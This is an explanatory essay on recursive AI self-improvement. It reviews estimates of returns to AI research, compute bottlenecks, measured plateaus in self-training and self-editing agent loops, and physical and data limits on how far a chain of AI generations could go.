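That level is also not quite what people mean by intelligence. Ord points out that A measures how cheaply AI can do research, so the model describes an explosion of labour. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. So unlimited growth in A would not by itself show that AI passes every level of capability.

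### Research productivity and the returns ratio

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises the paper as finding that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed substantially more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. Thorstad's argument against an intelligence explosion relies on the same kind of fall in research productivity.

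But research productivity can fall even when the returns ratio is well above 1. In Thorstad's own example of semiconductors, productivity fell 18-fold, yet output doubled about 21.5 times while research input doubled 4.2 times, a ratio of about 5. This ratio overstates what labour alone could achieve because, as Chan and colleagues note, Bloom's team measured research input by spending, which also pays for equipment. Chips also don't do the research that improves them. Even so, the example shows that falling productivity can't settle whether AI progress would accelerate. Jones's model already includes such a decline whenever β is positive, and the open question is whether AI labour would grow fast enough to outweigh it.

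### Estimates for AI research

Ho and Whitfill estimated the ratio in two ways. In the first, they measured research input by the number of papers published in a field, and output by estimates of how quickly algorithms came to need less computing power. Their central estimates were 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. For reinforcement learning, in which AI learns from rewards, the 90% interval ran from 0.38 to 2.71.

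Their second method used data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1, which means efficiency roughly tripled each year. With a weight of two-thirds on computing power, research input grew at about 1.15, so the ratio of efficiency growth to input growth was about 0.96. For language models, the two methods give central values on opposite sides of 1.

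Other researchers have used different fields and measures. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied computer chess in 2024. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in their 2025 Forethought report on software explosions, compared doubling times in several areas of AI with the growth of research input. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used computer vision for Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which simulates software progress with constant computing power. The newest estimate comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October, which also compares these earlier results:

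| Source | Basis | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of AI | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

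Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below it. The proxies could also bias the estimates in either direction. Language models use "residual connections", an idea inspired by work in computer vision, so counting only papers on language misses some of the research behind them. If research in neighbouring fields grew more slowly, including it would raise the ratio. But Chan and colleagues warn that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on it. If so, the true ratio with fixed computing power would be lower than estimated.

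Tadepalli's figure differs from the others because it measures the computing power needed to run an AI, which determines how many automated researchers a company can run. It comes mainly from the fall in computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Combining this with three estimates based on training gives efficiency growth of 0.92 a year, compared with staff growth of 0.86 a year at leading AI companies.

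Besides efficiency, Tadepalli's model includes the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If AI gets more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the remaining human work holds up progress. If it takes on new tasks without getting more efficient, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more work. An explosion requires both kinds of returns to be above 1. To estimate the second kind, Tadepalli combined METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's test suite, and found that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The resulting ratio is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

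Across 200,000 simulated combinations of the inputs, 49% produced an explosion. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges were chosen to span the published evidence. Efficiency had the lower returns of the two in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

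None of these simulations has a ceiling on A. The model includes a fixed number of human researchers, who keep progress above zero at every level even when AI adds little. The share of tasks that AI can do does have a ceiling of 100%, which it approaches but never reaches. An explosion in this model can therefore happen without full automation, provided the human share of tasks shrinks fast enough.

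Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define the threshold by what each new AI adds to research. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on capability. The threshold of 1 applies to this product rather than to the return to research alone. They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research input both roughly tripled each year.

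Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using AI, over a period in which the company's models gained about 16 points. That is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They conclude that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but was getting stronger. Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

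If the returns ratio stays near Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, progress could speed up quickly. Chan and colleagues average the underlying values to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. If the pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 19 months, so it would have to break down before then. Chan and colleagues expect computational and physical limits to push the ratio below 1 eventually. Returns would have to fall if there were a ceiling, but they can also fall without one.

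### The compute bottleneck

These estimates mostly treat labour as the only input to research. But researchers have to test their ideas, and experiments on AI need a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training of its models. If AI multiplies the number of researchers while the supply of chips stays the same, those researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

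How much a shortage of computing power slows research depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Ho and Whitfill consider a formula in which research input is K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where K is computing power for experiments and L is labour. With K fixed, doubling L raises research input by only 26%. The exponent of 1/3 on labour divides the returns ratio by three, which brings all their central estimates below 1. If progress instead needs both inputs in fixed proportions, research input can't grow once computing power runs short.

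Neither case produces a ceiling on A. With Chan and colleagues' averages for λ and β, and efficiency initially growing at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months, the growth equation gives:

| Role of computing power | r | Time for a 100-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| no bottleneck | 1.39 | about 14 months |
| labour partly replaces it | 0.46 | about 11 years |
| labour cannot replace it | −0.01 | about 56 years |

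The bottleneck may decide whether there is an explosion, but efficiency passes every level in all three rows.

Economists also use a formula that lies between the last two, in which labour can replace computing power easily at first and then less and less. With one plausible setting, according to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. This limits the speed of progress, but if ideas didn't get harder to find, each year would still bring about 30 years of progress at the earlier pace.

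There are several arguments that the bottleneck is weaker than claimed. The ratio of labour to computing power in AI research has already changed by orders of magnitude without either one halting progress, which counts against the simplest versions of the formula. Better researchers might also design more informative experiments or learn more from small ones. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can already extrapolate from very small training runs to much larger ones, and that some advances in algorithms need no experiments.

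More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but developers can't run more experiments if they have to test ideas near the size of the leading model and the efficiency gains go into making models larger. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour replaces computing power, using changes in their relative prices, but their results were inconclusive. We therefore can't say which row of the table is closest to the truth.

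Another reply is that the supply of chips need not stay fixed, since AI could help design and make them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that make one another more productive, and an economy that spends part of its extra output on research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds of about 50% that the software loop could sustain acceleration alone, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgements, and the loops with higher odds are also slower, because factories take years to build.

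A shortage of computing power can put a ceiling on capability even when efficiency has none. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability is

min(A, T) × T,

where T is the computing power used for training. If T is 10, capability rises from 10 to 100 as A rises from 1 to 10. After that, better algorithms add nothing until developers have more computing power. The example exaggerates a real pattern, since some of the most important advances in algorithms, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. The ceiling in this example comes from the fixed supply of computing power, and it would be there whatever the returns to research.

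### Returns outside the measured range

All these estimates describe the past few years and assume the same exponents will hold later. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones built his model for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, while an explosion would multiply research labour many times over within a few years. The model also puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

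Returns can also change as AI improves. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of running an AI, and AI research improves only one of them. Progress may accelerate at first, but even reducing that process's cost to zero would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and expect them because AI will very probably help more with some parts of model training than with others.

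The earlier equation with r = 1.5 and a ceiling of 1,000 shows what someone measuring the returns would see. At each level we can work out the local value of r, which is the percentage change in speed when A rises by 1%:

| Capability | Local value of r |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 1.39 |
| 333 | 1.00 |
| 600 | 0 |
| 900 | −7.5 |

Measurements up to level 100 suggest lasting acceleration, even though the ceiling is only ten times higher. Low returns can also precede an explosion. If r is 0.5 up to level 1,000 and a new kind of AI then raises it to 1.5, measurements below 1,000 would give no sign of the change.

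Ord concludes that returns measured over a finite range can neither establish nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. The same is true of unlimited growth at any speed, because two equations can match at every level measured so far, yet above those levels growth can stop under one and continue forever under the other. Ord still treats the local value of r as limited evidence, but suggests also looking at how r is changing and how far the generation time could fall. He adds that measurements near the threshold are the least informative, because the data are rough and tiny differences there lead to very different futures.

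## Where measured self-improvement loops level off

The estimates of returns to AI research come from records of papers, staff and computing power. Researchers have also run small-scale improvement loops directly. In these loops, an AI system changes part of itself, a test scores the result, and the changed system starts the next round.

The meaning of a plateau depends on which parts of the system the loop could change. Experimenters usually let the loop change one part, such as the AI's instructions and tools or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and keep the rest fixed. If θ is the fixed part, the improvement map is F(x, θ). A system x with F(x, θ) = x is at a fixed point only for that θ. It might improve again with a better base model or more chips.

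*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) sorts loops by how much of the system they can change. Some improve a product while the loop itself stays the same, some modify the agent, and a few modify the process that generates later modifications. AlphaEvolve, which helped lower the bound on the matrix multiplication exponent, is of the first kind. Its search procedure stays fixed, as *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out.

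### Models trained on their own answers

A language model can produce its own training data. It answers each question many times, grades its own answers without being given the correct ones, discards those it grades as wrong and trains on the rest. This loop changes the model's weights but not the architecture, the training method or the questions.

The loop can work only if the model is better at recognising right answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the difference the *generation–verification gap*:

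gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f).

J(f) is the accuracy of model f, and J(f[g]) is the accuracy of the answers that remain after model g has filtered them. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Suppose the model answers a question 100 times and is right 60 times. If it then keeps 54 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones, 75% of the kept answers are right, so the gap between J(f[g]) and J(f) is 15 points. A model that learned to imitate the kept answers perfectly would be right 75% of the time.

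Song and colleagues ran the loop on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before the first round, the models' accuracy ranged from 53.2% to 74.6%, and their gaps from 1.8 to 4.1 points. Within two or three rounds the gap was close to zero for all four, and the largest model levelled off about as quickly as the smallest. Some of the first-round gain in the two smaller models came only from learning to write answers in the required format.

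The gap can close because a model makes systematic errors when checking its answers. If the model always kept 90% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones, as in the example, the odds of a right answer would double each round. Accuracy would rise from 60% to 75%, 85.7% and 92.3%, and on toward 100%. Suppose instead that the check works this well on 80% of questions and favours the wrong answer just as strongly on the other 20%. Average accuracy then rises from 60% to 68.6%, 74.0% and 77.0%, and approaches 80%, because the model converges on wrong answers to a fifth of the questions.

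The experiments show signs of this. Song and colleagues measured how often at least one of k answers was right. This rose from round to round for small k but fell for large k, so the model had lost some right answers it used to find occasionally. (In the example, at least one of 16 answers is right for almost every question at the start, but for only 80% of questions at the end.) The decline disappeared when true answers replaced the model's own judgement, but remained when a stronger model did the checking, because that model also accepted some wrong answers.

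So this plateau comes largely from the check, and a loop with an exact check may improve much further. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go by playing itself millions of times, without any human games. According to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, within days it could defeat earlier versions that had already beaten the best human players. The rules of Go determine who has won, however strong the players are, but few tasks in AI research have a test that is as easy to run and as reliable.

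A model may also fail to improve at a task that is easy to check in principle. Checking a completed sudoku takes far less work than solving one, but when Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on 4 × 4 puzzles, only the largest benefited from filtering its answers. Its accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the accuracy of the smaller models barely changed. On trivia questions, filtering helped only slightly or lowered accuracy for models of every size, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either.

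### An equation for the plateau

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the same process with two quantities. U_s is the model's uncertainty about an answer it gives, and U_v is its uncertainty about the answer it selects from several attempts. Uncertainty here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer, so lower is better. The gap between the two, G = U_s − U_v, drives the improvement of both:

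dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)
dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Time t counts passes through the training questions, called epochs, and α, β, k and b are constants. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves an equation for G alone, with the solution

G(t) = b/k + δe^(−k(α−β)t), where δ = G(0) − b/k.

Both uncertainties approach their limits at the same exponential rate, like a chain converging geometrically to a fixed point. The total fall in the model's uncertainty is

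U_s(0) − U_s(∞) = αδ/(α − β).

If training doesn't improve the model's checking, β is 0 and the total is δ. If checking improves half as fast as solving, the total is 2δ, and at 90% of the speed it is 10δ. If checking improved as fast as solving, the gap would never close, and uncertainty would fall steadily to zero. Sun and colleagues assume that solving improves faster than checking, so their model converges by assumption. The fit can only show whether that assumption describes real training.

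Over ten epochs it did so fairly well. For the small language model Phi-4-mini, the exponential curves had an R² above 0.9, which means that they accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the measurements. Accuracy on the training questions rose as follows, where MATH is a set of competition problems:

| Model | Questions | Before | After self-training | With some outside answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
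| Phi-4-mini | MATH | 30.3% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | GSM8K | 73.4% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 36.0% | 49.2% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 63.1% | 88.7% | 87.9% |

The outside answers came from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. They raised the result on MATH by one to three points and made little difference on GSM8K. Better information from outside the loop can therefore raise the ceiling, though it didn't raise it much in these experiments.

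A good fit to uncertainty also doesn't quite predict ability. When two other Phi models trained on MATH, their uncertainty kept falling, but their accuracy also began to fall after several epochs. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models were learning from their own confident wrong answers.

The plateau also depends on earlier training. Among versions of a one-billion-parameter model, the loop had the strongest effect on the one with the least previous training. That version's remaining distance to its limit shrank by about 22% per epoch (a fitted decay rate of 0.244), leaving about 9% after ten epochs. The version that had completed the usual training had much less to gain. These plateaus apply to models with fixed size and initial training, and a developer can change both when building a successor.

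### Agents that rewrite their own code

A different kind of loop changes the scaffold but not the weights. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a coding agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature for itself and edits its own code. The system then uses a benchmark score to judge whether the new version is better, where the Gödel machine required a proof. It keeps every agent that can still edit code, and any of them can become the parent of a new one.

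Zhang and colleagues ran it for 80 iterations with a fixed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, making the edits. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, whose tasks are real problems in software projects. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many agents were side branches, so the 80 iterations don't form a single chain of 80 generations. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. A loop that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them and might have stopped there.

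The run ended after the planned number of iterations. It took about two weeks and was expensive, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains. They also ran a version in which the original agent, rather than its successors, made all the edits. This version improved at first, then quickly tapered off. The full loop, which differed only in who made the edits, evidently did not level off at the same point.

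Later systems changed other parts of the design. The Huxley–Gödel Machine chooses which agent to rewrite by looking at how well its descendants have done, since the best agent isn't necessarily the one that produces the best successors. (In Chalmers's notation, the agent with the highest G may not have the highest G′.) The Mendel Gödel Machine, by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), also compares an agent's attempts at different tasks, and different agents' attempts at the same task, to work out what needs fixing. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the procedure that proposes changes is itself open to change. The runs in the table all ended when they had used up a set budget:

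| System | Length of run | Test | Start | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 iterations | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 iterations | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | 80 iterations | Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 24 rewrites | SWE-bench | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 24 rewrites | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.2% |

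The rows aren't a ranking because the systems used different models and different selections of tasks. In a direct comparison with the same model and budget, the Huxley–Gödel Machine scored 73.3% on SWE-bench and 77.9% on Polyglot, lower than the Mendel Gödel Machine did on both.

All these systems keep the underlying language model fixed, and that model limits what a scaffold can do. When the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent ran on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% without further rewriting. On some tasks a scaffold may add nothing. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, another system that edits its own code, went from 17% to 53% on a sample of SWE-bench, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). But *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, the agent did no better than the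 bare model, at about 76%.

### Improving the improver

The hyperagent experiments are the most direct test of whether a loop can get better at improving. On two tasks other than coding, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot, the median scores after 100 iterations were 0.71 and 0.37. With the improvement procedure fixed, they were 0 and 0.21. (The starting score of 0 on the first task is misleading, because the initial agent only failed to give its answers in the right format.)

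Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested the evolved improvers on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 iterations the evolved improvers produced graders with a median score of 0.63, compared with 0 for the original improver. The evolved improvers had developed methods that were useful across tasks, such as recording scores and noting what had gone wrong.

But when the runs lasted 200 iterations and could keep editing their improvers, those that started with an evolved improver reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61. With five runs of each kind, that difference could easily be chance. The better improver saved time, but there is little evidence that it raised the final score. A grader designed by experts scored 0.67 on the same test, and 200 iterations starting from it raised the score to 0.70.

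Progress within a run was also uneven. One agent's own notes record 63% accuracy in predicting paper decisions at generation 55, 61% at generation 64 and 52% at generation 66, after an over-correction had made it accept almost every paper. Three numbers are too few to extrapolate a ceiling. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, because the tasks, language models and evaluation method were all fixed.

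### Full tests and short runs

A score that can't exceed 100% has to level off, even if the system keeps improving. After 24 rewrites, the Mendel Gödel Machine had only 6.8 points left to gain on Polyglot, so another 24 could not have repeated its rise of 42.4 points. The same agent still failed most of SWE-bench Pro, a harder test on which it hadn't trained, scoring 26.7%, up from 16.7% for the initial agent.

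A plateau near the top of a test is therefore weak evidence of a plateau in ability. A plateau well below the top, as in the self-training experiments, is better evidence that the loop itself can no longer produce improvement. A simulation by Liu and colleagues suggests how this could happen to a scaffold. It represents an agent as a list of design choices, each right or wrong. Rewriting improves the agent by correcting the wrong choices, so improvement stops once they are all right. Because the simulation assumes this limit, it can't show that one exists, but it may be a reasonable picture of a small scaffold around a fixed model.

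A run of successes is just as easy to over-interpret. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes AIDE², an agent that does AI research, such as running experiments to train better models, and applies the same methods to its own code. Each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that makes the next one, so the accepted versions are successors in the strict sense. In eight days without human help, AIDE² found seven successive improvements, including a new search strategy and better ways of managing its memory. The improvements carried over to four tests that were not used to select them, including one on weather forecasting. On all four, the best version did at least as well as a strong research agent that people had designed.

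This is good evidence that an AI can improve the way it does AI research. It is much weaker evidence about how far such improvement can go, since seven rises in a row are compatible with a ceiling just above the last one, a distant ceiling or no ceiling. The review *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026) treats it as an open question whether such improvement keeps compounding beyond limited benchmarks.

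AIDE² also leaves a large part of the system, the language model, outside the loop. It rewrote a research agent's code, but its published improvements don't include a new model to run that agent. To include the model in the loop, an agent would have to train a better one, run on it and use it to train the next. Zhang, Hu and colleagues considered letting the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite its own training code, but left this for later because training a new model takes so much computing power.

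### Faster research and a closed loop

Leading laboratories use old models to help train new ones, but people remain part of the process. Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, traces how engineers went from writing code by hand, to using short pieces of code from chatbots, to using agents that write and edit whole files. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's model Claude now writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its codebase, and engineers ship about eight times as much code as before 2025.

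Progress can grow less than eightfold when code output grows eightfold, because the rest of the research can become a bottleneck. Anthropic's staff reported only a fourfold gain in productivity.

Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up the same code, which trains a small AI model. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Because this test compares successive models, it comes closer to a real chain of AI generations than the scaffold experiments do. But every model starts from the same slow code, so the speedups don't multiply from one generation to the next. Code that engineers have already optimised for a large training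 run presumably has less waste to remove.

Progress in research judgement looks slower. Anthropic showed its models records of research sessions that were about to take a wrong turn. Mythos Preview chose a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that can design and develop its own successor entirely by itself. The company hadn't achieved this and didn't consider it inevitable, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. One future in Anthropic's report is an S-curve, in which the current trend flattens while existing abilities spread through the economy. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the report, the company thinks it more likely that efficiency gains will keep compounding while people still set the direction.

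Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told *Der Spiegel* that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI can't yet judge its own results well enough (Schlak, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, 2026). He called verification "the real gap". The same weakness stopped the self-training experiments, though in a laboratory people can judge the results themselves. If people stopped doing this, a loop that now makes steady progress might level off. Jeff Clune, who worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents, put the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five.

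Progress from one commercial model to the next also depends on inputs that no AI controls. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on it 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Together, these multiply effective compute about 11-fold a year. If AI took over all the work on algorithms but computing power per dollar and spending stopped growing, the same pace of algorithmic progress would give only 3-fold growth. AI would have to more than double the rate at which algorithms improve to keep up the present trend. Genewein and colleagues expect limits of some kind to bend the curve into an S-shape eventually, but they say it is unknown at what point this will happen, since the automation of AI research "has only just begun".

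## How far above human ability a limited chain could reach

Suppose the first gain is 10%, and each later gain, measured as a logarithm, is q times the one before. The logarithms of the gains add up to

ln 1.1 × (1 + q + q² + ...) = ln 1.1/(1 − q),

so the chain's ceiling is 1.1^(1/(1−q)) times its starting level. That is 1.21 times the start for q = 0.5, 2.6 times for q = 0.9, 117 times for q = 0.98 and about 13,800 times for q = 0.99. The size of the first gain matters too. If the first generation doubles capability and q is 0.9, the ceiling is 2^10, or 1,024 times the starting level, instead of 2.6.

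We therefore can't conclude much from the existence of a ceiling until we know its cause. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists six possible causes: the limits of intelligence itself, the supply of matter and energy, the type of hardware or algorithm, the training data, and weaknesses in the AI that starts the chain. These could set ceilings at very different heights, and a chain stops at the lowest ceiling it can't get around.

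### Matter and energy

Genewein and colleagues name four physical limits on any intelligent system. Their values follow from the constants of physics:

| Limit | What it restricts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | energy needed to erase a bit | at least 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules at room temperature |
| Bremermann's limit | processing speed of matter | about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram |
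| Bekenstein bound | information in a region | about 2.6 × 10^43 bits for one kilogram within a radius of one metre |
| Speed of light | communication | about 300,000 kilometres per second |

Current computers are far below these limits. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations a second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10^(−13) joules per operation. Even if every operation had to erase 100 bits, a chip at Landauer's limit would use about 2.5 million times less energy.

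Far more energy is also available than computers now use. The Sun emits about 4 × 10^17 times the power of a one-gigawatt data centre. Multiplying the two factors gives about 10^24 times the computing power of such a data centre filled with H100s. Nobody knows how to build anything close to this, but a computer that avoided erasing bits could in principle go further.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, estimate that effective compute could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching physical limits. At the recent pace of roughly tenfold a year, that would take 20 to 30 years. Genewein and colleagues calculate that ten years at this pace would allow 10 billion copies of an AI to run for each one that can run today, which is more than the human population.

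Reaching other stars would raise the limit slowly. Ord points out that our sun is one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and that growth beyond the solar system is slow because the volume within reach grows with the cube of travel time. Distance also makes it harder for a very large AI to think as a unit, because a signal takes about 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit and roughly 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

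These figures are for computing power, and nobody knows how much capability a given amount of it produces. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much computing power, a factor of 10^24 allows only 24 more steps, but capability could rise by the full 10^24 if it grows in proportion to computing power. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, calls the matter in the universe a definite upper limit on intelligence, but adds that we are obviously far from it.

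The human brain is probably not close to the physical limits either. Its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, 2.5 million times slower than light.

### Better software on the same chips

AI could also improve a lot without any new hardware. Davidson and Houlden of Forethought simulated software progress from the point where AI has just taken over all AI research, with computing power held constant. They estimated that the best possible software could get the same results as the software at that point with between a million and 10^16 times less computing power. They also assumed that the returns to research would fall as software approached this limit.

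In their results, AI had about a 60% chance of making more than three years of progress, at the recent pace, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of making more than ten. The low end of their range for the ceiling is six orders of magnitude, or about six years of progress at tenfold a year, so a ceiling that low would rule out a ten-year jump.

Davidson calls the estimates behind this range especially speculative. He asked various people how software might become more efficient than the brain and how large the gains might be, then had others review the answers. In reply to a reader, he accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation assumed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

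Early data would not narrow the range much. If efficiency starts with gains of 10%, a ceiling of 10^6 corresponds to q = 0.993 and a ceiling of 10^16 to q = 0.997. The second gain would be about 9.9% with the lower ceiling and 10.0% with the higher one.

Developers can use more efficient software to run more copies of an AI without making any single AI more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues therefore think a plateau near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for groups of AIs. Even if each AI stayed at the human level, millions of fast copies could share experiences and work together. They count a system as superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

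It is uncertain whether copies alone could meet this standard. Human organisations benefit from specialists who know different things, while today's groups of AIs gain mostly from working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question how much similar AIs can gain from cooperation.

### Types of hardware and algorithm

A chain can also level off at the best silicon chip or the best neural network, far below what physics allows. Genewein and colleagues explain how algorithms could level off this way. A practical AI can't search every possible hypothesis or plan, so its designers build in assumptions that rule out most of them. These assumptions make learning much faster, but they can also exclude the best answers. More computing power won't help the AI find those answers unless someone changes the assumptions.

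Today's language models do better if they spend longer on a question, but the benefit levels off fairly quickly. Genewein and colleagues conclude that this method alone would not take a human-level AI to superintelligence. This kind of limit lasts only until someone finds a better approach, as when new methods for matrix multiplication got past the limit of the laser method.

### Data and experiments

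Large language models learn mainly from human writing, and developers may run out of new high-quality text later this decade. Models can generate more text, but simply training each model on the previous model's output can make performance level off or decline. Genewein and colleagues think that simulations and practice in interactive environments may provide enough data, so the shortage may slow progress rather than stop it.

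Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, proposes a deeper limit that he calls the *abstraction barrier*. An AI trained on human concepts might combine them brilliantly but be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Suppose a modern model were trained on as much text as today, all of it written before Newton. It seems very unlikely that it could work out general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation or calculus.

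AI could still make major discoveries under this limit. Genewein and colleagues note that AI has already produced a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can become infinite in a finite time. But they regard automated proofs as exploration within concepts that people supplied. They also expect that a group of AIs could become superintelligent even if the barrier kept each member at human level.

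Overcoming the barrier might require experiments, because new concepts have to fit the physical world. Chemical reactions take time, and nobody can simulate the weather or a living organism accurately for long. This could slow AI progress to the pace of laboratory science, but it would not by itself limit how capable AI could eventually become.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses the need for data to argue against the intelligence explosion that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described. Benthall models an AI as a system that predicts by Bayes' rule,

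P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H)/P(D),

where P(H|D) is the probability of a hypothesis H given the data D. The AI can improve its predictions in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start with a better prior, the probability P(H) that it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. But Benthall holds that it has no intelligent way to choose one without data.
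- It can get better data, which has no fixed bound but requires contact with the outside world.

An AI that only rewrites its own code therefore reaches a limit set by its data and hardware. Suppose it has to estimate how often a coin lands heads from 100 tosses. If the coin is roughly fair, even perfect reasoning leaves a typical error of about five percentage points. Reducing that error to half a point would take 10,000 tosses.

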